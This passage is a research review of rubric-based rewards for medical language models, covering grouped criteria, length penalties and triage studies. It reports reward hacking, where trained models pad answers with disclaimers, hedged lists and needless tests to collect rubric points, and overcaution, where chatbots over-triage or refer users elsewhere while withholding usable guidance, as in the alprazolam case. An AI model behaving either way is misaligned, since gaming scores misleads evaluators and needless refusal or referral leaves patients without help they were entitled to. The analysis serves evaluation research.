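A group's points are the sum of its criteria's points, ignoring minus signs. For a negative criterion, "holds" means that the answer avoids the fault. The calf rubric might become three groups:

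| Group | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: assessment today, warning signs | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Work-up: ultrasound, risk factors | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Follow-up | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 30 | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |

Answer A loses the credit for its warning signs because it doesn't tell her to be seen today, so its lead disappears. Each group also has a failure clause, which states when the group earns no points regardless of what else the answer contains. Suppose the follow-up group fails if the plan would delay urgent care. Answer A suggests an appointment in two weeks, so it loses that group's 3 points too and drops to 12/30 (40%), behind Answer B.

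The result depends on the grouping, however, because missing even a minor criterion in an all-or-nothing group loses all of that group's points. If follow-up belonged to the urgency group, answer B would fail that group for not arranging follow-up and score 0%, while answer A would keep 40%.

Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. In the car accident rubric, the 32 criteria became four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. An answer that fails the 59-point group on recognising the emergency but passes the other three still gets 174 of 233 points, or about 75%. The researchers acknowledge that their method leaves fewer units that can compensate for one another but doesn't prevent compensation.

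In practice, a language model writes a short description of each group, including its failure clause, and the grader returns one verdict per group. With the formula, a program would combine separate verdicts on each criterion, and the grader's errors would accumulate. If the grader wrongly marked one in ten met criteria as unmet, an answer that met all eight criteria in a group would pass that group only 43% of the time.

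Qwen3-4B trained with this reward scored 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 when trained with the sum, and its coverage was slightly higher, at 35.0. Its appropriateness was still 17 points below that of the untrained model, which the researchers describe as conservative and which met few of the case-specific criteria. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, down from 11,700 with the sum but more than three times the untrained model's 3,000.

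The other judges rated this repair differently. Doubao-lite scored the model trained with groups at 75.9, close to the untrained model's 78.0, while GPT-5.6-luna scored it at 20.3, well below the untrained model's 33.7. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the model trained with groups, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 80% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

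Other researchers make some criteria conditional on others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward for its content, so answer A would score zero. Points for other criteria then can't make up for the omission. But if none of the sampled answers tells the woman to be seen today, all of them score zero, including any that came close, and the model can be left with nothing to learn from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had the same problem when it merged all the criteria for a case into one group, because about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers then received identical rewards.

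Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the points for a criterion when an answer fails another criterion on which it depends. If ultrasound and follow-up both depend strongly on the same-day assessment, their default setting leaves answer A with 20% of the points for each, or 1.4 for ultrasound and 0.6 for follow-up. With its 10 points for warning signs and risk factors, answer A then scores 12/30, or 40%, while answer B stays at 50%.

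Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.9 on HealthBench-500 when Lv and colleagues trained it with this rule, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 54.6 for cancelling the dependent points entirely. They consider hard rules brittle when the grader's rulings are noisy, since one mistaken ruling can cancel credit earned elsewhere. A softer rule seems safer for training, although these are again rubric scores and don't measure whether a reader without the rubric would prefer the answers.

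### Shorter answers, heavier weights and one overall score

To test whether adding up points was the cause, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives averages over three runs of Qwen3-4B with each reward, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
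| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical items weighted threefold | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Sum, with one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

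Length alone can't explain the difference between the rewards, because shortening the answers by 42% hardly changed their appropriateness, and the models trained with groups scored higher with much longer answers. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show how an additive reward would work if answers stayed near their original length.

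A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept answers short, at about 4,100 characters, and held appropriateness at 49.3. But coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

The result of giving critical criteria more weight is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. This version tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria. It also gave no points for formatting and duplicates and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into small penalties. If all criteria had started with equal weight, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the available points from 13.5% to about 38%. In the calf case, tripling the 10 points for same-day assessment is enough to put answer B ahead, by 35/50 to 20/50. The change didn't help, though it should have helped at least a little if the trained model's main fault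 was collecting minor points in place of critical ones.

One possible reason is that the answers usually included the key advice already, buried under other material. More points for including it wouldn't make the model move it to the top or cut the rest. Another is that the grader gave credit for critical items the answers lacked. Tripling the weight would then triple the false credit too. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

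The simplest change was to have the grader read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This raised appropriateness to 36.7, about as well as the grouping did. Groups that earned partial credit reached 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule can't explain the improvement. The researchers accept this and claim only that the better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion alone and then adding up the results.

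The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the same two rewards in a different medical model after 200 training steps. Its length-adjusted scores include a penalty for long answers.

| HealthBench test | Sum of points | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Hard, length-adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| Professional, length-adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |

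The model trained on the sum met more of its training criteria (89.6% compared with 72.9%), and its answers grew to about twice the length. The report suggests that an overall score stops rising once further items no longer change the grader's impression, while a sum rises with every item. This is useful independent support, though the overall score does better only after the deduction for length.

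An overall score is still a poor way to find omissions. Fox and colleagues found that graders detected missing facts in clinical notes much better when they judged each fact separately. Gringras reports that the IatroBench grader marked 329 answers as addressing all the critical actions, but also marked at least one critical action as missed in 98 of them. Developers may therefore need separate judgments to measure omissions, even if a single score makes a better reward.

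### Whether the sum or the rubric is to blame

Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw a similar decline after training, attribute it to what the rubrics leave out. Most of the points in their rubrics reward content, and few criteria penalise errors, padding or irrelevance, so a model can get worse in those respects without losing points. They describe their evidence for this as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the decline to adding up points. Its best evidence is the run that grouped the criteria without changing their wording. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. Faults the rubric leaves out can't explain that improvement, because the criteria covered the same things before and after grouping.

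Faults that no criterion mentions could account for much of the rest. Grouping can't penalise them, so the researchers added failure clauses. In the edit test, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the plain sum by 0.3 points, but it lowered the reward by 1.4 when the original criteria were grouped and by 5.8 with the failure clauses. However, removing most of those clauses from the training reward lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so either the clauses missed most of the faults that mattered or the model worked around them.

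Results from outside medicine also suggest that adding up points isn't the only cause of the harm. The researchers trained separate models on science, dialogue and writing and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether the answer avoids repetition. The additive reward lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing, so adding up points doesn't seem to be harmful with every rubric. The damage was greatest in medicine, where simply naming an item raised the score most in the edit test.

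The run with one added criterion gives some support to both explanations. The criterion requires the answer to address what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping the original criteria did, as Mahmoud's explanation predicts. Appropriateness also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 when the criterion was added to the groups with failure clauses, and from 36.7 to 44.1 when it was added to the single overall score. The added criterion and a different way of combining the rulings did better together than either did alone, so each probably corrects a problem that the other does not.

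The added criterion had two advantages over an ordinary one. It was worth as much as an average group, or between a sixth and a third of the new total, and it required nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria used to measure success. The grader also applied it crudely. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained answers that had failed this criterion, it rated 52% of the rulings as unwarranted.

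That criterion mostly detects excess material. The grader failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it. The failure rate rose to 82% after the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric, but only to 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The other repairs were hardly more sensitive to a deletion. Removing the key advice lowered the plain sum by 0.9 points, the single overall score by 1.2, and the reward with groups and failure clauses by 2.2. When the grouped reward also included the added criterion, it fell by only 0.2, even though training on that combination had raised appropriateness to 43.1.

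## Hedging, extra tests and referral as ways to collect points

A model can earn points in many cases without working out what the patient needs. It can list everything that might be wrong with a caveat on each item, recommend every test that might help, or tell every user to see a doctor. Training can produce this behavior without any planning by the model, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward.

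Mahmoud and colleagues sorted criteria by what they require. One kind requires a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. The table shows how much of each kind their model satisfied before and after training with the strong grader. The model had trained only on RubricHub's criteria, not on HealthBench's.

| What the criterion requires | Share of RubricHub's weight | Met before and after | Share of HealthBench's weight | Met before and after |
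|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer or advice to seek care | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | 18.6% | 45.4% → 56.2% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% → 58.4% | 4.7% | 40.1% → 48.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% → 46.1% | 12.6% | 32.5% → 43.2% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% → 33.7% | 31.6% | 32.6% → 41.2% |
| No unwanted content of a given kind | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% | 14.7% | 73.9% → 69.4% |

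On RubricHub, scores rose by 35 percentage points on criteria for disclaimers and by less than 13 on criteria for specific statements. Advice to consult a professional fits almost any medical question, whereas a specific statement requires knowledge of the relevant fact. Disclaimer criteria carry only 8.4% of the weight but account for about 2.9 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total score, or just over a fifth.

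The HealthBench figures, which are based on criteria written by physicians, are less striking. Disclaimers rose by 10.8 points, hardly more than lists did, so the model didn't pick up disclaimers much faster than other content.

The category also mixes empty phrases with advice that patients need. The researchers' example from HealthBench is a criterion that "advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation". That advice could be the most important part of an answer about a swollen calf, so some of the new disclaimers may have fixed omissions. But judges without the rubric were told to mark down missing warnings, and their safety ratings hardly changed after training. Most of the new disclaimers probably did little for safety, unless new errors elsewhere in the answers cancelled out the benefit.

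### Listing every possibility

An answer might tell the woman with the swollen calf that she may have a strained muscle, a clot, a burst cyst behind the knee, a skin infection or a blocked artery. It would then satisfy any criterion that requires it to mention one of these. A grader could seldom mark the answer as false, because it presents each condition only as a possibility. HealthBench's accuracy axis also rewards answers for signalling uncertainty where the evidence is weak.

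A few criteria discourage this. Some negative criteria name a particular wrong diagnosis, and communication criteria can penalise an answer that is hard to follow. For the message "My baby has a fever", one of the two consensus criteria favours a long conditional list, but the other fails an answer that is too wordy.

Deployed chatbots also give answers of this kind. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes the reply that ChatGPT-5.5 gave in May 2026 to the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply starts with self-care, such as lying down and sipping water. Next comes advice to call 911 if the dizziness is new or severe, or comes with any of more than a dozen other signs. It then lists common harmless causes and ends with questions about food, drink, other symptoms and whether the user can walk steadily.

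Nothing in the reply is unreasonable. A rubric with one criterion each for self-care, warning signs and questions would give it full marks. Hua and colleagues argue that the user needed only a few questions with brief safety precautions at this point, and that somebody who is actively dizzy may not read as far as the questions.

Their benchmark is meant to detect this. It has 500 cases built from medical dialogues and patient messages, and it reveals each patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, one of four next steps is correct: asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending a non-urgent appointment or recommending urgent care. A grading model classifies each answer as one of the four. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages. When the correct step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did so, and many of the others recommended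 care before the patient had supplied the missing facts.

That figure comes from models instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. They may have asked fewer questions because they were told to be action-oriented, although the full instruction improved overall results in 10 of the 11 models. A public health doctoral student and a medical trainee reviewed the doubtful cases, so practising physicians might disagree with some of the labels.

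A list of possibilities is sometimes the best available answer. A user who sends one line and may never reply is probably better off with clear instructions for two or three situations than with only a clarifying question. But when a rubric adds up points, the fifth possibility can add as many points as the first, even when it makes the urgent one harder to find.

### Recommending every test

Each criterion that names a test rewards an answer for including that test, and extra tests usually carry no penalty. Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for recommending the right test, and a model estimates a 70% chance that this is ultrasound and a 30% chance that it is a D-dimer blood test. Recommending only ultrasound earns 4.9 points on average, while recommending both earns 7.

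The model could also add a CT scan of the lungs, which this patient doesn't need unless she has chest symptoms. If one rubric in ten deducted 5 points for a needless scan, the model would lose 0.5 points on average by adding it. Adding the scan would still raise its expected score whenever the chance that a 7-point criterion requires it was above about 7%, though a doctor would want a much better reason to order one.

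Rubrics penalize needless tests only where the rubric's author foresaw them. In the editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an unwarranted high-risk medical test left the reward almost unchanged.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing models with ten physicians. Each patient description called for separate decisions on whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. The majority view of three physicians served as the correct answer. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than individual physicians did, and this tendency grew when the researchers changed the patient's gender or rewrote the description in a more emotional or anxious tone.

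Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee steady advice. GPT-4o matched the majority on 91.7% of decisions, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the description became more colourful. Not every model erred only towards more care. DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended needless care and also often failed to recommend care that patients needed, which suggests poor judgement of individual cases more than consistent caution.

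The comparison probably favors the physicians slightly, because their own votes helped set the standard. It also uses old models, most of which were released before HealthBench, so training on HealthBench's criteria can't explain why those earlier models recommended too much. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers' general training for helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible. Rubric rewards could still strengthen this tendency.

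### How the criteria treat referral

Advice to seek care earns points in two ways. Many case-specific criteria reward it directly, including the disclaimer criteria that hold nearly a fifth of HealthBench's weight. The consensus criteria on emergencies are more demanding, because what they reward depends on how urgent the case is:

- In an urgent case, the answer has to send the user to emergency care clearly and early. The worsening tuberculosis patient from OpenAI's examples belongs here.
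- In a conditionally urgent case, the right level of care depends on facts that the user hasn't given. A fever in a newborn is an emergency, while a fever in a lively ten-month-old often isn't. The answer should ask for the missing facts or explain which of them would make the case urgent.
- In a case that isn't urgent, sending the user to an emergency department counts as a failure.

The criteria on hedging follow similar reasoning. A caveat earns points where there is real uncertainty, but shouldn't earn anything on a settled question.

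An answer that sends everyone to hospital would thus score well on the urgent cases and badly on the rest. But few physicians would think to write a penalty for the milder advice to see a doctor at some point, and in many cases another physician has written a criterion that rewards it.

### When it pays to refer everyone

A short calculation shows how much the penalties matter. Suppose an urgent referral earns 5 points in a share p of all cases. Among the other cases, a share q deducts 5 points for a needless urgent referral, and the rest ignore it. Compared with a model that refers nobody, a model that refers everybody gains 5p points per case and loses 5q(1 − p). Referring everybody pays when the gain is larger:

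**p > q(1 − p), which is the same as p > q ÷ (1 + q)**

| Share of the other cases that penalise a needless referral (q) | Share of urgent cases above which referring everybody pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

If 25 of 100 cases are urgent and q is 20%, referring everybody to hospital earns 125 points on the urgent cases and loses 75 on the 15 cases with a penalty, a net gain of 50. A model that recognised exactly which cases were urgent would earn the full 125, so training still favours good judgement in a model that is capable of it. A small model that can't tell the cases apart still gains 50 points by referring everybody.

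The threshold also applies to a single case. When q is 20%, a model maximises its expected points by referring any patient with more than a 17% chance of being an urgent case.

HealthBench's real values are unclear, but its structure gives some idea. The emergency theme has 482 of the 5,000 conversations, just under 10%, and some of those aren't urgent. If urgent referral earned points only in that theme, sending everybody to an emergency department would raise a model's score only if it lost points in fewer than about one in nine of the other conversations. Advice to see a healthcare professional earns points far more often and seldom loses any. Rubric scores therefore probably encourage models to recommend routine appointments too freely, but give them much less incentive to send everybody to hospital.

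### What deployed chatbots recommend

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it requires. A system that referred everybody would have almost no under-triage but a lot of over-triage, so readers can recognise this pattern only if a study reports both.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI developed alongside HealthBench. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race, sex and what the family thought, which produced 960 answers. The system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately.

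ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of patients who could safely have stayed at home, mostly by a single level, to a scheduled appointment. It advised none of them to go to an emergency department. It under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. When physicians considered both an emergency visit and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours acceptable, it chose the appointment 72.7% of the time. Because rubrics reward mild referral, training on them would be expected to produce this readiness to recommend a routine appointment, but other kinds of training could produce it too.

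ChatGPT Health also over-triaged less when it had more information. For patients who could stay at home, the over-triage rate was 95.3% when the description gave only symptoms and 34.4% when it included test results and vital signs. One case described a young man with a sore throat and a slight temperature. Without a test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health usually told him to see a doctor within two days. When the description included a negative test, it said every time that he could stay at home. This looks like caution about a missing fact, and the appointment would at least have provided the test.

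The figure for missed emergencies deserves less weight than it has received. It comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the system did not under-triage any cases.

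The format of the question also affects how often models under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models one version of each of the same 60 descriptions. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when they answered a natural message in their own words, and 21% when they had to answer the same natural message with one letter.

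Every under-triaged free-text answer had recommended same-day care, which the grading models classed as care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to escalate depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. Such conditional advice could be hedging or the first turn of a sensible conversation. Rubrics mostly grade single-turn answers, and a single turn isn't enough to tell which it is.

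Two more studies give both error rates for newer chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers patients' questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

| Subject | Chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
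| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In both studies, the chatbot with the least under-triage also had the least over-triage. If the chatbots differed mainly in how cautious they were, those with less under-triage would have more over-triage. The differences in over-triage are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that any chatbot avoided missing emergencies by referring everybody. On the high-risk breathing questions, under-triage was still 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok 4.1.

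Older and more specialised tools are even more cautious. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across studies and over-triage from 8% to 29%. One conventional symptom checker over-triaged 57.1% of the time. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 service. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to an emergency department, while the NHS checker offered a patient with acute glaucoma a call from a nurse. Both chatbots also over-triaged a kidney infection, and Gemini mentioned possible kidney damage or sepsis. These cases are illustrative, as there are too few to estimate triage rates reliably.

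No evidence yet connects rubric training to the triage errors seen in deployed chatbots. A before-and-after comparison of a small model showed that rubric training made disclaimers and lists more common. Several studies of deployed chatbots found that they recommended more care than necessary, though mostly only slightly more, and also missed emergencies. None of these triage studies compared a chatbot before and after rubric training, and developers train their products in many other ways at the same time.

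### Whether referral replaces the guidance a patient needs

Besides over-triaging, a model might refer the user to a doctor instead of giving advice the user could act on, so that the referral hides an omission. Gringras designed IatroBench to look for this.

The benchmark has 60 scenarios. In 54 of them, the useful answer conflicts with what a cautious model tends to say, and in the other six, caution is correct. Gringras, who is a physician, wrote a reference answer for each scenario and a list of six to eight critical actions. On the omission scale, 0 means that the user has a workable way forward, 3 means that the answer points only to help the user has already said they can't get, and 4 means that it doesn't engage with the situation at all. Claude Opus graded 785 answers from six models:

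| Model | Average omission harm (0–4) | Answers scoring 2 or more | Average commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 97.7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 24.0% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 15.9% | 0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 16.7% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 15.9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 13.6% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.2's result includes 18 blank outputs, each of which scored 4. Without them, its average is 0.64, the lowest in the table.

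Forty-four of the scenarios form pairs in which a patient and a doctor ask about essentially the same problem, which helps to separate missing knowledge from withheld knowledge. Opus graded eight of these pairs action by action. For actions that conflict with safety training, five models covered 68.9% when a patient asked and 82.0% when a doctor asked. For the other actions, they covered 71.2% and 72.9%. The models seem to have withheld mainly advice that conflicts with their safety training.

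In the alprazolam case, Claude Opus offered the patient referrals instead of a schedule, including some to doctors she had said couldn't or wouldn't help. As grader, Opus gave those answers an omission score of 2.

Most of this harm goes unrecorded under a different way of grading. The benchmark's other grader, Gemini 3 Flash, used a rule that an answer can't score above 1 if it offers at least one practical way forward that fits the user's constraints. A refusal that sends the user to an emergency department usually meets this condition. Of the 551 answers that Opus marked as having some omission harm, Gemini scored 477 (86.6%) as 0.

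Opus may have been too harsh. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, graded 100 answers under the rule that Gemini used, and they agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other. On the seven answers that Opus also graded, Opus's grades averaged 1.43 and the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Both physicians gave 0 to an Opus answer that refused to provide the alprazolam schedule and referred the user elsewhere. Either the rule led them to overlook the missing schedule, or they thought the referral was an adequate answer. Gringras favours the first explanation, but the data fit both.

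Completeness criteria handle this problem better than a scale with such a rule. If a rubric has one criterion for the tapering schedule and another for finding a prescriber, a response that only gives the referral meets the second criterion but not the first. The referral can hide the omission only if the rubric's author wrote no criterion for the schedule, or if points for other advice outweigh that criterion.

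Referral without useful guidance was uncommon in most of the models, even in scenarios chosen to provoke it. Opus also labelled the main reason for missed actions in 540 answers. It chose "generic deflection" for 20 of Llama 4's 90 answers and only one of the 450 from the other models, and "hedging" for 22 of Llama 4's answers and five to eight from each of the other models. Nobody checked these labels independently, and some contradict the grades for the same answer. Still, Llama 4 did badly whether a patient or a doctor asked, which points to weak medical knowledge more than to a habit of deferring to professionals.

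Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients. The results didn't support this, but a comparison of only five models was unlikely to show it even if it was true. IatroBench also provides no evidence about rubric training in particular, because nobody outside the companies knows what rewards these models received.

### What needless care costs

Gringras compares cautious models to doctors who practise defensive medicine, which means ordering tests to avoid being sued. He cites a survey in which 93% of 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania said they did this. Another study he cites estimated the cost of defensive medicine in the United States at $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, but its researchers rated the evidence for that figure as low-quality.

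A needless scan can expose a patient to radiation, leave them with a bill, or reveal a harmless finding that leads to more tests. Needless emergency visits can also harm other people by adding to crowding. Hua and colleagues cite reviews that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. Those reviews concern crowding in general, and it is hard to say how much chatbots add to it.

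The answer depends partly on whether people follow the chatbot's advice. In one study from the systematic review, 60% of users who got over-cautious advice intended to follow it. In another, 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but small studies are unlikely to record rare events.

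### The case for cautious referral

It makes sense for a chatbot to refer some people who turn out to be fine, because missing an emergency is usually much worse than causing a wasted appointment, and a chatbot can't listen to a chest or press on a calf. Doctors do the same when they assess patients by telephone.

The referral calculation can also be used to defend the rubric. Suppose that missing an urgent case does five times as much harm as a needless referral. To minimise expected harm, a doctor should then refer any patient whose chance of being an urgent case is above 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17%. The rubric produces the same threshold when a fifth of the other cases carry a penalty. If physicians consider a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold should be about 5%, and that rubric makes models too reluctant to refer. A high rate of over-triage therefore doesn't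 prove that a model is collecting points. Judging that requires knowing how harmful each error is, which physicians who write rubrics seldom quantify.

Gringras accepts that readers who worry about people treating themselves on a chatbot's advice may want to discount his omission scores. He replies that caution assumes the user can reach a doctor, and that someone who can't may have to choose between the model's guidance and none. That argument is strongest when the user has run out of options, and it isn't clear that the user in the alprazolam case had. His reference answer describes the ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure, because ten days is too short for a safe taper.

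Cautious referral also has to be specific to be useful. In the calf case, answer A tells the woman to see a doctor in two weeks if her leg hasn't improved. If the physician had replaced her 10-point criterion for assessment today with the wording of a typical disclaimer criterion, such as "advises seeing a healthcare professional", a grader could correctly rule that answer A meets it. The answer would then score 30/30 without telling the woman to have her leg examined today.

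## Length penalties, safety gates and criteria against excess

Researchers have tried to fix rubric scores by deducting points for long answers, writing criteria that penalise excess, or adding safety gates. A safety gate caps or voids the score when an answer omits a critical element or contains a dangerous one. The calf case shows that these changes correct different faults.

Suppose a concise answer meets all five original criteria in 2,000 characters. A padded answer also meets all five but takes 6,000 characters because it lists a dozen causes and recommends a CT scan of the lungs that the woman doesn't need. Answer A also has 2,000 characters but doesn't tell her to have the leg examined today.

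| Scoring rule | Concise answer | Padded answer | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric points only | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Length deduction, HealthBench Professional rate | 100% | 88% | 67% |
| Length deduction, HealthBench Hard rate | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| Gate on same-day assessment | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Penalty of 5 points for the needless scan | 100% | 83% | 67% |

A length deduction doesn't lower answer A's score. At the higher rate, it lowers the padded answer's score almost to answer A's, even though the padded answer does tell her to be seen today. The safety gate voids answer A but doesn't penalize the padding.

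### How the length adjustment works

HealthBench Professional adjusts each answer's score for its length:

**adjusted score = rubric score − c × (characters in the answer − 2,000)**

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1 here, and the penalty per character, c, is 0.0000294, so every 500 characters above 2,000 lower the score by 1.47 points out of 100. Any reasoning the model writes before its final answer doesn't count toward the length. KMed-31B's developers also apply the formula to answers under 2,000 characters, so an answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.94 points. For HealthBench Hard they use a rate of 0.0000784, or 3.92 points per 500 characters, which they attribute to OpenAI.

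The adjustment is needed because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, took the same approach for Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 Chinese-language items. They told two models to answer 406 of the open-ended cases concisely, normally or in detail, and found that the score rose by an average of 0.0000575 per character, or 5.75 points per 1,000 characters. This rate isn't directly comparable with the HealthBench rates, because a Chinese character usually carries more information than a letter.

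The individual estimates ranged from 0.0000420 to 0.0000793, depending on the model and the type of case. A single rate therefore deducts too much from some models and too little from others. When Zhao and colleagues applied their rate to ten models, the ranking stayed the same on cases built from laboratory reports and changed slightly on simpler scenarios. They use the adjusted scores to check the ranking and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

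### What still pays after the deduction

A rate estimated this way cancels only the average gain from writing more. Text that earns more points per character than average still raises the score, and stock advice can easily earn that much.

Suppose a rubric has 50 positive points and one criterion is worth 5 of them. Meeting it adds 10 points to a score out of 100. At the HealthBench Professional rate, that gain offsets the length penalty on about 3,400 extra characters, or more than 500 words. At the HealthBench Hard rate, it offsets the penalty on about 1,280 characters.

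A 100-character sentence advising the user to see a healthcare professional would incur a penalty of 0.3 points at the lower rate or 0.8 at the higher one. Adding it raises the expected score if its chance of earning the 10 points is above 3% or 8%, respectively. Criteria for disclaimers and advice to seek care make up nearly a fifth of HealthBench's weight, so the chance will often be much higher. An 800-character list of possible causes would need a 24% chance at the lower rate and a 63% chance at the higher one. The higher rate could discourage long speculative lists, but neither rate would do much to discourage a one-line referral.

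The length deduction is weaker still in HealthBench Professional, where rubrics average about two criteria. If two criteria have equal weight, meeting one adds 50 points, enough to offset the deduction for 17,000 characters. A model would raise its expected score by adding any 500-character paragraph with more than a 3% chance of meeting one. The small number of criteria probably limits padding, since most extra paragraphs won't match either of them.

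Length adjustment can also reward omissions. A needed step that no criterion covers has no effect on the unadjusted score, but its length lowers the adjusted one. Farrow and colleagues found that deleting a critical step left the HealthBench score unchanged in more than half of their pairs. If such a deletion removed 600 characters, the adjusted score would rise by 1.8 points at the lower rate and 4.7 at the higher one. Training a model on adjusted scores would therefore slightly favor leaving out whatever the rubric's author had overlooked.

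Nor does shortening an answer necessarily make it more suitable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit during training hardly changed appropriateness.

### Raw and adjusted scores of current models

KMed-31B's developers ran four models on both benchmarks, without extended reasoning, and used GPT-5-mini as the grader. Gemma-4-31B-IT is the general model they trained to make KMed-31B. The average lengths in the table are calculated from the size of each deduction.

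| | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | KMed-31B | Gemma-4-31B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 38.6 | 38.3 | 41.9 | 23.0 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 41.2 | 32.0 | 25.3 | 18.5 |
| Average characters, Hard | 1,700 | 2,800 | 4,100 | 2,600 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 62.4 | 67.9 | 50.2 | 37.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 59.1 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Average characters, Professional | 3,100 | 5,500 | 4,400 | 3,300 |

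Adjusting for length changes which model comes first on both benchmarks. KMed-31B leads HealthBench Hard on raw points but drops to third after the adjustment. Claude Opus 5 leads HealthBench Professional on raw points but falls just behind GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers are much shorter.

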